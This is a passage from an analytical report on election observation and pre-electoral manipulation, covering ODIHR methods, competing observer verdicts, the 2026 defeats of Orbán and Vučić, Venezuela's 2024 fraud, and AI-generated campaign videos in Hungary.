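The observers criticised the districts, the 71-candidate rule, the commission and the lack of spending limits. But they could only recommend changes for a later election, and a government can ignore recommendations for years. Some of the advice on drawing Hungary's districts dated from 2012. The observers also rated the voting positively at 99% of the polling stations they visited on election day, and a government can truthfully quote that figure.

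### How rule changes fare on the four tests

A rule change is easy to see because parliament votes on it and publishes the text. The combined effect of several changes is harder to notice if parliament passes them years apart, or puts an important one among technical amendments that few people read.

Changes to electoral rules are easier to attribute than any other kind of pre-electoral manipulation. The law has a date and a recorded vote, and a party with two-thirds of the seats cannot blame a rogue official or an independent media owner. The party's motive remains uncertain.

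Rule changes do worst on the third test because the incumbent has rewritten the rules that an observer would otherwise accuse it of breaking. International standards help where they are precise. An observer can measure whether a district is more than 10% too large, but no treaty specifies how many candidates a party should need for a national list. The Venice Commission said it was not in a position to evaluate the details of Hungary's new boundaries, and concentrated on how parliament had adopted them.

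Researchers have a better baseline for rule changes than for media bias or threats, because they can recount the real votes under the old rules. Scheppele's figure of six seats for winner compensation in 2022 is an estimate of this kind. But a recount assumes that everyone would have acted the same way under different rules. Hungary's opposition parties merged their lists in 2022 because the rules disadvantaged parties that ran separately, and many supporters of Jobbik, the most right-wing of the six, voted for Fidesz instead. A recount of the 2022 ballots cannot show how those people would have voted if Jobbik had been able to run alone without helping Fidesz win.

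## How observers changed their methods, and how governments responded

Observers who come only for election day cannot see a law that parliament passed two years earlier or a threat that a mayor made the month before. Observer organisations recognised this problem early. In 1994 the governments that now make up the OSCE asked ODIHR to observe elections before, during and after the vote, and ODIHR has since extended its work to almost every stage of the electoral cycle. Governments that disliked the observers' conclusions have found ways to dilute, discredit or avoid them.

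### What observers added, and why

ODIHR published its first observation handbook in 1996 and the European Union published its own in 2002, according to Bush and colleagues. In 2005 many observer organisations signed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which sets common standards and gives signatories a way to hold each other to account. By 2026, 54 international and regional organisations had endorsed it.

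ODIHR also wrote guides to particular parts of election observation, which the table lists by year of publication. Missions often used a method for years before ODIHR wrote it down, so the dates show when each method became standard practice.

| Addition | Problem it addresses | ODIHR guide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | An incumbent can write its advantage into law | 2001 |
| Long-term observers | Short visits miss the campaign | 2007 |
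| Media monitoring | Contestants get unequal or hostile coverage | 2012 |
| Checks on voter registers | Rolls can contain false names or omit real voters | 2012 |
| Campaign finance | One side can outspend the others or hide its donors | 2015 |
| Follow-up of recommendations | Governments ignore old advice | 2016 |
| Election disputes | Commissions and courts can favour one side | 2019 |
| Social networks | Much of the campaign has moved online | 2021 |

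A pair of long-term observers may live in a region for a month, attending rallies and meeting officials, candidates and journalists. They see far more of the campaign than short-term observers, but they learn about threats and favours mostly from other people. Legal analysts work from documents, so they can examine a ten-year-old law as easily as a new one.

When the International Election Observation Mission checked the voter registers for Hungary's 2026 election, it reported that people trusted the register of voters living in the country, but it had serious concerns about the postal register. The law let third parties collect and deliver postal ballots, and organisations aligned with Fidesz did so. This made abuse possible, but the observers did not establish how many votes it affected.

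Campaign-finance observers depend on the records the law requires. Hungarian parties did not have to report their spending before election day, and no authority monitored campaigning by outside groups as it happened. Observers could criticise these gaps, but they had no official accounts showing how much each side was spending.

Election disputes are much better documented. Before election day, Hungary's National Election Commission reviewed 236 complaints and appeals and refused on formal grounds to consider half of them. It rejected every complaint about campaigning before the official campaign, because the campaign had not yet started. In 48 cases about misuse of public office and resources, it dismissed nearly all complaints about activities that favoured the ruling party and upheld the few about activities that favoured the opposition. The Constitutional Court then overturned all five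 supreme court rulings it examined on their merits, each time in the ruling party's favour.

Such totals can mislead, because one side may file weaker complaints. But the observers also compared similar cases. For example, when parties used children in their campaigns, the commission found violations by the opposition but not by Fidesz. Comparisons like this are good evidence of selective enforcement, and observers can make them before anyone votes.

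ODIHR also keeps a public database of what governments have done about its past recommendations, so a new mission can check whether a problem is old. Hungary's parliament had amended its electoral law extensively since 2022 without explicitly banning the misuse of state resources in campaigns, and ODIHR recommended such a ban in its final report of 30 November 2026. None of the report's ten key recommendations concerned how polling stations handle ballots.

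Observers are starting to assess how well a state protects online debate, as well as how candidates behave in it. When ODIHR (2026) opened its mission in Serbia in September 2026, its list of subjects included the campaign on social networks and the authorities' arrangements for detecting disinformation.

### Where current missions put their people

ODIHR's Serbian mission began on 16 September 2026, 39 days before the vote. It had 14 experts in Belgrade and 30 long-term observers, who went out to the regions from 25 September. ODIHR also planned to request 300 short-term observers to arrive several days before election day. In Hungary, its mission arrived on 26 February, 45 days before the vote on 12 April, with 17 experts and 18 long-term observers. On election day, 389 people observed the voting and the count. ODIHR supplied 218 of them, and two parliamentary assemblies supplied the rest.

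The PACE parliamentarians depended on ODIHR for most of what they knew about the campaign, and PACE acknowledged that its delegation had used ODIHR's long-term observation and its legal and media analysis. According to Hispán, PACE had not observed any election in Hungary since the country joined the Council of Europe in 1990, so it had no earlier observations of its own for comparison.

Short-term observers made up nearly nine-tenths of the planned Serbian mission but would account for a smaller share of its working days. By election day, the 14 experts and 30 long-term observers would have worked about 1,450 days between them. The 300 short-term observers would each work one day on election day, for a total of 300 days, plus some time for briefings.

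Coverage is a bigger problem. On election day, 150 teams of two can visit a good share of polling stations because they know where the stations are and when they open. During the campaign, 30 people have to follow events across a whole country without knowing where a threat or a favour will occur. These observers also arrive late. By the time ODIHR's mission opened in Serbia, CRTA had been recording officials' activities there since May.

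"Elections are a process, not a single day," said Eoghan Murphy, who headed both missions. But a country's authorities limit how early observers can start. ODIHR needs an invitation before it can send a team to assess what kind of mission is necessary, and the authorities decide when to call the election. Hungary's president set the date on 13 January, so even a full mission that left that day would have had only three months before the vote.

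Domestic observers can work all year, if the law allows them to. Hungarian law has no provision for non-partisan citizen observers at polling stations. Civil society groups found ways around this, and the joint report that Political Capital published draws on the experiences of hundreds of ballot counters, observers and voters. EPDE's *Hungary*, a statement by a European network of citizen observer groups, calls for a reform that would let citizens monitor elections, and ODIHR's final report recommended the same. This reform would probably improve coverage of the campaign more than a few extra foreign experts would, since local observers can notice when a mayor or an employer starts behaving differently.

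### A good election day on an uneven playing field

In Hungary, observers rated the voting positively at 99% of the 1,431 polling stations they visited, but concluded in the same statement that there was "no level playing field". These findings can both be true because the first is about voting at polling stations and the second is about whether contestants competed on equal terms. Observers used very different methods to reach them.

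At each polling station, observers answer the same questions, such as whether staff checked identity documents and whether the ballot box was sealed, and then rate the station as a whole. Because hundreds of observers use the same form, the mission can add up their answers. If the 1,431 stations were a random sample, the margin of error on the 99% would be about half a percentage point.

The polling stations that observers visit are not quite a random sample. Mochtak and colleagues cite research showing that observers visit too many urban stations and too few remote ones. This probably matters little for the Hungarian result. Even if bad voting had been five times as common at the stations they did not visit, observers would have rated about 95% of those stations positively.

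The 99% also depends more on the observers' judgement than it seems to. At 12% of the stations, some voters did not mark their ballots in secret, and at 9% several people were in a booth at the same time. Observers still rated nearly all of these stations positively because they thought the voting was sound overall. A stricter team might have reported a lower figure from the same facts. The form also does not show whether a villager voted for Fidesz because she feared losing a workfare place.

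Observers could not reach their finding about the playing field by filling in a form. They had figures for some things, such as each party's airtime, the size of each district and the outcomes of complaints. But no common unit exists for adding a hostile news programme to an oversized district or a minister's gift packages. Murphy, quoted in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), gave examples instead of a score: the government's use of its own messages to amplify the ruling party's campaign, the end of spending limits, and the rise in public funding for parliamentary groups.

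Judgement of this kind is open to challenge but not arbitrary, because critics can check each example, and in Hungary the main ones all favoured the same party. ODIHR reached the same conclusion in its final report, after seven more months. It is much harder to say how uneven the playing field was, or whether it was worse than in 2022.

In Serbia, observers again rated every stage of election day positively at the vast majority of polling stations, while ODIHR found that equality of campaign opportunities was "seriously compromised". The contrast between election day and the campaign was weaker there, because observers also had serious concerns about reports of physical violence on election day.

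### How evidence becomes a verdict

Observers can report a problem without condemning the election. Kelley found that they were more willing to condemn elections for blatant cheating than for subtler faults, such as administrative problems or unfair rules. An incumbent can therefore gain from switching to a pre-electoral method even if observers fully describe it, as long as they give it less weight than ballot stuffing.

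Considerations unrelated to the election can also influence observers' verdicts. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) cites Kelley's finding that monitors tend to gloss over malpractice in countries at risk of civil war, and another study that found the same tendency where the main opposition is Islamist. Observers may fear that a harsh verdict will start a conflict. That is a serious reason for caution, but it means a violent country can get a better report than a peaceful one with the same faults.

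Mochtak and colleagues tested ODIHR's judgement by analysing the text of 303 final reports from 1995 to 2020, more than 8,700 pages. They picked ten reports on very good elections and ten on very bad ones, which made 100 possible pairs of one good and one bad. For each pair, they used a computer program to identify the words typical of a good or a bad report and to score the remaining reports by those words. The averaged scores matched V-Dem's expert ratings of the same elections fairly well, and the ratings accounted for about 61% of the variation in the scores. The match improved over the years, which suggests that better methods made the reports more reliable.

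The close agreement between ODIHR's reports and V-Dem's index of clean elections is weaker evidence that ODIHR judges early manipulation well. The index covers matters such as registration, vote buying, intimidation and irregularities in the vote, but not media bias, so the agreement cannot show that ODIHR gives the right weight to a broadcaster controlled by the government. V-Dem's experts may also have read ODIHR's reports, although Mochtak and colleagues doubt that this explains the agreement. Larger missions wrote more critical reports, either because more observers find more problems or because ODIHR sends more people to troubled elections.

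### Whether to give an overall verdict

ODIHR prefers to compare each part of the election process with the commitments that governments have made, while some observers sum up an election in a phrase such as "free and fair". "Election observation is not a judgment on a country or its institutions," its director, Maria Telalian, said in September 2026.

A clear verdict from observers is easier to use than 40 pages of qualified findings. Donors who reward endorsed governments need an endorsement they can recognise, and a plain statement helps citizens judge whether others will join a protest. Without a verdict, each side quotes the findings it likes, and a foreign government that wants good relations with the winner can cite the positive ones.

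A single verdict on an election has to combine findings that don't belong on one scale, and the verdict can depend on how they are combined. Suppose an observer scores Schedler's seven conditions for a democratic election from 0 to 1, giving 0.95 to six of them and 0.2 to voters' freedom to learn about the candidates. The average is 0.84, which looks like a decent election. If the observer multiplies the scores instead, as Schedler's remark about multiplying by zero suggests, the result is 0.15. Averaging therefore favors an incumbent that concentrates its manipulation in one stage and keeps the others clean.

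A wrong verdict can also do great harm. Critics accused the Organization of American States of condemning Bolivia's 2019 election hastily and from faulty data analysis, and the government fell amid the protests that followed. Detailed findings are easier to correct than an overall verdict because an error in one finding doesn't invalidate the others.

Separate conclusions for the campaign and election day, as in Hungary, seem the best compromise. They avoid combining the two into one misleading judgment, and they are short enough for a news report. They work only if observers present the campaign as equally important, since a government will otherwise treat a good election day as the overall verdict and play down problems in the campaign.

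### Inviting friendlier observers

A government that expects criticism from some election observers can arrange for praise from others. After Azerbaijan's parliamentary election in February 2020, the OSCE concluded in a 42-page final report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. In a ten-page document, the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, found the election competitive, open and free. Observers from another regional body, GUAM, declared that the election had met the OSCE's own standards.

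Bush and colleagues classify the CIS and GUAM as low-quality monitors. Such groups may send a handful of people only for election day, visit few or no polling stations, and sometimes praise the election before the polls close. Bush and colleagues identified 141 organisations that observed national elections between 2000 and 2020. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of elections at the start of that period and 39% at the end, when they attended about as many as high-quality monitors did.

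The presence of low-quality election monitors is weak evidence that a particular government means to cheat and has invited them for cover. Bush and colleagues found only limited evidence that less democratic countries were more likely to host such monitors. Close ties to Russia and membership of regional organisations made up mainly of autocracies were better predictors. Russia began to promote these groups after critical observer reports in neighbouring countries were followed by popular uprisings. Regional organisations may also expect their members to invite each other's observers, which is why even South Africa, a democracy, has hosted monitors that Bush and colleagues rate as low-quality.

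Monitors with a low rating can still criticise an election. The Southern African Development Community, which sent the monitors in South Africa, does not let its missions publish their final reports, but its observers openly criticised Tanzania's 2025 election.

In Hungary in 2026, the authorities accredited 16 international observer organisations. Some had long records, but several had not endorsed the Declaration of Principles and had no proven experience of observing elections abroad. The official observers described the accreditation as inclusive. Accrediting such a mix of organisations also makes it harder for voters to know which observers to believe.

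### What competing verdicts do

Disagreement between observers is common. Morrison and colleagues estimate that between 1990 and 2012, 46% of the elections criticised by at least one mission also received a competing assessment from another. From 2000 onward, the figure was 55%. Only a few Western missions observed Azerbaijan's elections in 1998 and 2000, but more than 20 groups of all kinds observed its 2013 election.

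To find out whether this helps governments, Morrison and colleagues studied elections in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies. They used observers' statements as reported in the international media, because the public mostly learns about observers from the news. Their model predicted about 12 protests or other contentious events after an election when all the observers were critical, and fewer than two when the verdicts conflicted.

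A government that can attract friendly observers may also be better at preventing protest in other ways, such as by having a strong police force. Observers may also disagree most about elections that are only moderately flawed, which would anger fewer people. Morrison and colleagues tried to account for such differences with several statistical methods, and they also ran a survey experiment in Turkey in which they assigned the verdicts at random. People who read conflicting verdicts thought better of the election and supported protest less than people who read only criticism. The experiment measured attitudes, not whether anyone would have protested, so the large drop in contentious events is less certain than the effect on attitudes.

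Friendly observers can help a government even when they fail to convince voters, because a voter who cannot tell one mission from another may conclude that nobody knows what happened. Bush and colleagues cite a study from Tunisia in which observers from the Arab League, many of whose members are autocracies, increased an election's credibility more than observers from the European Union or the United States did.

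If competing verdicts reduce the risk of protest, they also reduce the pressure on an incumbent to manipulate early, so a government can invite low-quality monitors instead of hiding its methods. In the worked example from the first section, an incumbent that removed the risk of protest by inviting friendly observers would move half a point of manipulation back to election-day fraud.

### Attacking observers and displaying openness

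Governments can also try to make critical observers less credible or more cautious. In 2003, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan objected to what they saw as OSCE interference in their internal affairs. The following year, the presidents of nine former Soviet republics accused the organisation of double standards. Robert Mugabe used a similar argument after Zimbabwe's 2013 election, contrasting approval from African observers with criticism from "Anglo-Saxons".

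Mochtak and colleagues tested the Russian-led group's charge of double standards and found that ODIHR's reports on the group's members were more favourable, not less, than expert ratings would suggest. They call this a pushback effect, in which years of complaints made the observers more lenient.

The evidence for it is suggestive at best. The raw figures show no difference between the Russian-led group and other countries. A modest difference appears only after adjusting for factors such as wealth and mission size, and it is about two-fifths of the typical gap between ODIHR's scores and the experts'. Mochtak and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not involve pressure: some governments may have changed their methods faster than observers learned to document them. That would fit the shift to less visible manipulation.

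Governments sometimes have grounds for criticizing observers. Morrison and colleagues note that European Parliament delegations have written superficial and friendly evaluations of some post-Soviet elections, which conflicted with those of other European missions. A government that complains about inconsistent standards may be partly right and also be hiding fraud.

Other governments advertise their openness. Azerbaijan's government installed webcams in some polling stations so that anyone could watch the voting online. The political scientist Fredrik Sjoberg studied the cameras and argued that they discouraged ballot stuffing but led officials to falsify the count instead. A camera can record someone stuffing a ballot box but not whether the results sheet is accurate. If Sjoberg is right, manipulation moved to later in election day, and the government could still cite the cameras as proof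 of good faith.

### The missing invitation from the United States

A government's simplest response to observers is not to invite them. The OSCE had observed 12 federal elections in the United States since 2002, including six midterms, but had received no invitation for the midterms of 3 November 2026. Cohen (2026) reported this on 16 September in *These international observers have monitored US elections for decades*. A week later, ODIHR (2026) and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly confirmed it and called the decision regrettable. They noted that all OSCE states had committed in 1990 to inviting observers from the other members.

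The administration gave two reasons. A State Department official said the OSCE should concentrate its limited resources on elections where it could have the greatest impact (Hindustan Times, *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms*, 2026). A White House spokesperson said American citizens would observe American elections (Heilprin, *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms*, 2026).

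The argument about resources has some merit, because observers had called the 2024 election well run and a mission to a large country is expensive. But ODIHR wanted to send one, and the administration had pressed the OSCE to cut its budget, as CP24's *Europe security body says monitors not invited to U.S. elections* (2026) notes. The preference for American observers rests on a principle that would apply equally to any country, including those whose elections the United States has criticised.

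Hostility to international organisations could explain the decision to withhold the invitation, without any plan to manipulate the vote. In December 2025 a senior US official had threatened that the country would leave the OSCE unless the organisation made serious reforms. Kelley told Cohen that, given the administration's attitude, an invitation would have been more surprising, and that withholding it sent no new signal. Critics of the administration, already worried about the Justice Department's plan to send its own monitors, saw the decision as one more sign that the White House wanted fewer checks on the election, but the decision alone does not show which interpretation is right.

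It probably had little practical effect on election day. Each state decided whether to let foreign observers into polling stations, and American groups could still watch the vote. The larger loss was the outside assessment ODIHR had expected to make of changes in electoral law since 2024.

The decision may matter more in other countries. In Hyde's account, refusing observers hurts a government because it identifies the government as a cheat. Suppose 60 of 100 governments are honest and all 60 invite observers, while 10 of the 40 that cheat refuse, so every refusal comes from a cheat. If five honest governments also refuse, for reasons of sovereignty or cost, a third of the refusals come from honest governments, and donors can no longer treat a refusal as proof of cheating. A government that can refuse observers without raising much suspicion has less reason to move its manipulation to the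 months before the vote.

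## When pre-electoral advantages fail to secure victory

An incumbent that avoids observers' criticism can still lose the vote. In 2026, voters removed Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, although both governments had friendly media, public money and dependent voters. Two well-known defeats are a poor guide to how often such advantages fail, so a larger set of elections is a better place to start.

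### How often incumbents lose

Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party that was eroding democracy sought re-election. Thirty of these incumbents lost, 22 of 54 in democracies (41%) and 8 of 51 in autocracies (16%).

Most incumbents in the data stayed in office, but the figures can't be used to measure how much manipulation helped, because they include no incumbents who respected democratic rules. The data also exclude leaders who expected to lose and chose not to run. The gap between democracies and autocracies partly reflects how countries are classified, since experts are more likely to call a country an autocracy if its opposition has little chance of winning.

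Corrales and Stokes (2026), in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, counted leaders instead of elections. In 20 of the 27 cases of democratic erosion they identified since 1999, the leader left office without completing a transition to authoritarian rule. Six lost re-election and term limits stopped another six. Counting leaders gives a more hopeful picture because a leader can win several times before losing. Orbán won three elections as the sitting prime minister after 2010 and lost the fourth, which is a defeat rate of 25% when counting elections but 100% when counting leaders.

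To learn which incumbents voters punish, Hern and Jacob also measured the scope of an attack on democracy, meaning how many kinds of institution the incumbent weakened at once, and its visibility, meaning how easily ordinary citizens could recognise it as undemocratic. Jailing opponents, for example, is more visible than packing a court. Hern and Jacob found that incumbents who used more visible repression were more likely to lose, mainly in democracies. Scope made no clear difference overall, but in autocracies, incumbents who attacked more kinds of institution were more likely to stay in power, perhaps because they had already secured control.

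In democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in visible repression was associated with a rise of about 15 percentage points in the incumbent's chance of defeat. The estimate for subtle repression was 10 points, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero. The two estimates are not clearly different, so the data are stronger evidence that voters punish visible repression than that they overlook subtle repression.

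Hern and Jacob hand-coded incumbents' acts in 51 elections after 2016, using Freedom House's annual country reports. Their codebook, *Conceptual Framework*, classifies restrictions on ballot access, misuse of state resources and gerrymandering as subtle, and it classifies blatant fraud and changes to term limits as visible. The data omit any method that Freedom House did not know about. The coders also judged acts mainly by type and did not measure how many voters noticed them. Keeping the main challenger out of a presidential race might therefore count as subtle, though few voters would miss it. The sample is also small once democracies and autocracies are separated.

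### Hungary, April 2026

After 16 years in power, Fidesz lost 38.6% to 53.2% on a record turnout of 79.6%. Explanations usually start with discontent. Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026) points to living standards that had been falling since autumn 2022, the highest inflation in the EU and failing public services. A scandal also broke in 2024 over the pardon of a man convicted of covering up child sexual abuse.

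Surveys support this account. In the two weeks before the vote, the political scientist Grigore Pop-Eleches surveyed 2,400 people online. Respondents were especially dissatisfied with domestic issues such as the economy, corruption and health care, according to Good Authority's *The end of Viktor Orbán's 'Hungarian model'?* (2026). After the vote, the pollster Medián asked people to explain the result in their own words. Daily News Hungary reports that 49% named corruption, 19% falling living standards and 15% lies.

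The Medián figures should be read with some caution. Medián asked why Fidesz had lost, so respondents were explaining the whole country's behaviour and not necessarily their own. They also answered within days of a landslide, and 59% remembered voting for TISZA (Telex, *66-25*, 2026), a larger share than actually did.

Discontent alone doesn't explain why Fidesz lost in 2026 and not earlier. Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, point out that corruption and poor services were not new, and that the government had shifted the blame for them in three previous elections. Pop-Eleches adds that TISZA's message was much like that of the opposition's failed campaigns.

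The challenger, Péter Magyar, had broken with Fidesz in 2024 and refused to ally TISZA with the older opposition parties. Borbáth (2026), in *Explaining Tisza's Hungarian breakthrough*, argues that this made his promise of a fresh start more believable. RevDem's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) notes that this also suited an electoral system that rewards the largest party. Other parties then stood aside to avoid splitting the vote.

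Unity alone cannot explain the result, because the opposition's joint list lost in 2022. Magyar seems to have reached voters that the alliance could not. Atlatszo (2026) found that Fidesz lost more than 200,000 rural voters, while TISZA won about half a million more rural votes than the alliance had. Both changes were larger than those in other types of settlement.

TISZA was new and had little money. Folsz's *How Civil Society Defeated Orbán* (2026) gives much of the credit for its victory to more than 2,500 local groups, known as Tisza Islands, which supplied the party's campaigners and much of its funding. Some of that money may have come from disappointed businesspeople. RevDem's *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State* (2026) argues that local entrepreneurs had profited as subcontractors on EU-funded projects until most of that funding stopped in 2022, and that the government's inner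 circle then kept more of what remained.

The islands also made it safer to help. In *Dr. Folsz*, an interview with Gultasli, Folsz explains that the islands had loose ties to the party, so members could choose how publicly to take part. Lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, told Folsz that they saw more retaliatory dismissals after TISZA appeared. But TISZA began to lead the polls about a year and a half before the election, and a threat of future punishment is less frightening if the government may lose power before carrying it out.

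This effect should be weakest among the people who depend most on the government. The invented villager expects to lose €150 by disobeying the mayor and would pay €20 to vote freely. If she comes to believe that the government has a 60% chance of falling, and that the threat would end if it did, her expected loss drops to €60. That is still more than €20, so she obeys. A neighbour who would also pay €20 to vote freely, but whose expected loss was €40, would now expect to lose only €16 and could vote as he likes.

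Review of Democracy reports that, across Hungary's 3,155 settlements, Fidesz did better where more residents had little schooling. It attributes the pattern to state television and to dependence on mayors for work and aid. The exceptions tended to be places with active civic groups or business owners who did not rely on the government. Settlement averages cannot show how any individual voted, and some poor voters may simply have preferred Fidesz. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that pressure and propaganda had stopped working everywhere.

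A Hungarian civic network called DE Action Community spent months identifying places prone to vote buying and the brokers involved. According to Folsz (2026) in *Civic Mobilization to Defend Electoral Integrity in Hungary*, the network warned brokers that they were being watched and sent more than 2,400 volunteers to about 500 high-risk polling stations. Its documentary on vote buying had 2.2 million views before the election. In the targeted places, Fidesz did worse than expected, turnout was lower, and the sudden rises in turnout that occur when brokers bus in voters largely disappeared.

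The fall in turnout is the strongest evidence among these results, because national turnout set a record. The drop in Fidesz's vote is weaker evidence, since the party lost ground across the countryside. DE chose the stations because they looked suspicious, so they differ from the rest. Some brokers may also have moved their efforts to villages without volunteers, as party agents did in Ghana.

Vote buying was probably too small to decide who governed. Journalists reported plans to deliver up to 600,000 votes for Fidesz, but TISZA won by roughly 900,000. Even if the plans had fully succeeded, they would not have closed that gap unless many of those voters would otherwise have chosen TISZA. But vote buying could have changed the result in some close districts and so denied TISZA its two-thirds majority.

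Demeny and Krekó argue that Fidesz's leaders came to believe their own propaganda that Orbán was irreplaceable and the opposition weak. Political Capital makes the same argument, but Krekó works there, so this counts as one account. Brussels Signal's *What actually happened in the election* (2026) also blames friendly pollsters who predicted a Fidesz victory. In January, for instance, *Poll* (2026) in the pro-government daily Magyar Nemzet reported that 46% of Hungarians expected to be better off under Fidesz and 30% under TISZA.

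A flattering poll may be published to encourage supporters, so its publication is weak evidence that ministers believed it. Less flattering polls were also public, including one from June 2025 in which Medián found that more people expected TISZA to win. That same month, the government's majority abolished the limits on campaign spending, which suggests that the government was not complacent.

There is better evidence that the propaganda had stopped persuading voters. The share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war, the government's main campaign theme, fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, according to Demeny and Krekó.

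### Serbia, October 2026

Vučić, whose party had governed for 14 years, called an early election for 25 October and conceded on election night. The electoral commission repeated the vote at 53 of the 8,392 polling stations before it completed the count. The Student List won 53.0% of the vote and Vučić's list won 39.0%, according to the Government of Serbia's *РИК објавио резултате са свих 8.392 бирачких места*. Turnout was about 68.8%, and the Student List took 140 of the 250 seats to 103 for Vučić's list, Xinhua's *Serbia's student-led list wins parliamentary election with 140 seats* (2026) reports.

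The vote shares are almost the same as in Hungary, but the winner received 56% of the seats in Serbia and 71% in Hungary. TISZA can therefore change the constitution alone, while the Student List is well short of two-thirds.

Corruption is also the leading explanation for Vučić's defeat. In November 2024, a railway station canopy in Novi Sad collapsed and killed 16 people. Many Serbians blamed corruption in public building projects, and students led two years of protests, according to Gec (2026), in *Declaration of final vote results in Serbia paves way for student movement*. The students then put forward a list mostly of professors, teachers and other experts, most of whom had hardly any political experience.

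The order of events supports this explanation, since a disaster led to a protest movement, which won an election. But it doesn't show how much anger about corruption mattered compared with anger about prices or fatigue with a long-ruling party. Serbians had accused the ruling party of corruption for years without voting it out, so, as in Hungary, a new challenger probably mattered as much as the grievance.

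The opposition vote was even more concentrated than in Hungary. Only the two main lists and ethnic minority parties won seats. Two years of protest had also given the student movement volunteers and contacts across the country before the campaign began, which may have helped it as the Tisza Islands helped Magyar.

It is less clear whether Vučić misjudged public opinion. An incumbent who calls an early election may expect to win, but may also fear that waiting would hurt their chances.

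### Venezuela and fraud as a reserve method

Venezuelan authorities barred the leading opposition politician, María Corina Machado, from the July 2024 presidential election. Her supporters united behind a little-known substitute, Edmundo González. Tally sheets that the opposition collected from polling stations and published online showed him ahead by about two to one. The electoral authority nevertheless declared the incumbent, Nicolás Maduro, the winner and did not publish results for each station.

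Maduro had manipulated the election before election day and, when that failed, still controlled the vote count. A government that relies mainly on pre-electoral manipulation can thus keep election-day fraud in reserve.

Under the cost model used earlier, an incumbent would use the reserve only if the fraud needed to win cost less than office was worth to it. Suppose observers have tripled the unit cost of fraud, so that f points cost 3f²/2, and the incumbent values office at 200. If its earlier methods leave it 5 points short, closing the gap costs 37.5 and it cheats, but at 15 points short the cost is 337.5 and it concedes. Orbán and Vučić each lost by about 14 points, which might help to explain why they accepted the result.

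Venezuela does not fit this version of the model, because Maduro was much further behind and his officials falsified the result anyway. In the model, each additional percentage point of fraud is harder to obtain, but officials who announce a false total can add 30 points as easily as 5. Their success then depends on whether the courts, the police and the army will defend the announcement.

Exposing fraud deters a government only if someone can punish it. The Venezuelan fraud was easy to observe, especially because the tally sheets gave outsiders a baseline, but exposing it did not put González in office. Corrales and Stokes count Venezuela and Nicaragua as the only two cases in which an elected leader turned a country into a consolidated authoritarian system. The United States eventually removed Maduro.

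### Why the three elections ended differently

In all three countries, voters dissatisfied with the government united behind one main challenger. The governments differed in what they did about it.

| | Hungary 2026 | Serbia 2026 | Venezuela 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the main challenger stand? | Yes | Yes | No, but a substitute could |
| Did the official count reflect the vote? | Well enough to show that the government had lost | Well enough to show that the government had lost | No, according to the published tally sheets |
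| What did the incumbent risk by losing? | Corruption investigations | Investigations of corruption, fraud and violence | Prosecution, including on existing US charges |

An incumbent can lose despite fraud in the count if the fraud is too small to change the winner. In Serbia, some of the detentions after the election were for suspected election fraud.

The consequences of losing are hard to compare, because many become clear only afterwards. Gec reports that by early November, Serbian authorities had detained senior police officials, a bank owner and nine policemen suspected of torturing or harassing student protesters. Vučić called this "revolutionary terror", although his party still controlled the outgoing government. Hungarian investigators also made high-profile arrests after April. Both leaders conceded despite such risks, so fear of prosecution does not always lead an incumbent to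 falsify the result. Maduro may have had more to fear, but he also had firmer control of the institutions that could have forced him out.

Neither defeat is evidence that the election was fair. Imagine a government whose media control and public spending add 5 percentage points to its vote share in a two-party race. In three elections its honest support is 46%, 47% and 48%, so it wins with 51%, 52% and 53%. In the fourth its honest support falls to 40%, and it loses with 45%. Someone who saw only the last election might conclude that the methods had failed, even though they added as many points as before. Any assessment of such methods should include Orbán's three earlier victories and the 75 incumbents in Hern and Jacob's data who did not lose.

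The two defeats also provide little evidence about the effect of excluding opponents, because both governments let their strongest challenger run. Folsz concludes that local organising like Hungary's works best where elections are unfair but winnable, and less well where bans, fraud or harsh repression prevent a change of government. A ruler who studies Orbán's defeat might decide to hold fairer elections, but might equally decide to bar challengers like Magyar from running.

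## AI in pre-electoral manipulation and what observers can see of it

Before Hungary's 2026 election, government actors spread deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, on a scale no other EU country had seen, according to Political Capital's *Synthetic Influence* (2026). Such videos are the most visible way for an incumbent to use AI because a party publishes them openly. Outsiders have much less evidence when a chatbot argues with one voter at a time, when state media influence the answers chatbots give, or when officials use software to pick out individuals. Incumbents have already used some of these methods, but the evidence for others comes from experiments, which show only what a government could do.

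### AI-generated videos in Hungary's 2026 campaign

In January 2026, the Budapest branch of Fidesz posted an AI-generated video in which a girl waits at home while her father, a Hungarian soldier, is executed in a war. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, calls it the most memorable example of the governing side's use of AI. In another video, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, phones Péter Magyar late at night and speaks to him in Hungarian. The International Election Observation Mission found the two videos on the official Facebook accounts of Fidesz and Viktor Orbán, both labelled as AI-generated. Other videos from political actors were about alleged plans by TISZA to raise taxes or bring back conscription.

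Many videos similar to those official posts came from accounts with no known owner. EDMO cites the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, which found small Facebook pages of obscure origin aiming war videos at voters in the justice minister's district. Lee and Roache (2026), of the news-rating company NewsGuard, identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts that attacked Magyar with AI videos, including fabricated news reports and clips of talking animals. The videos had about 10 million views. TikTok removed a network of 107 fake accounts in Hungary that criticised TISZA. It also removed a network of 45 accounts in Ukraine that tried to undermine politicians including Orbán. An anonymous account that helps the incumbent may belong to the party, a foreign government or an enthusiast, and observers can seldom tell which from the videos alone.

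The observers also found that no Hungarian authority took responsibility for overseeing the online campaign. The media authority had no legal duty to look for disinformation. It expected people to complain to the platform first, and it did not report accepting any complaints during the election period. The election commission received 62 complaints about social media, 14 of them about one AI video.

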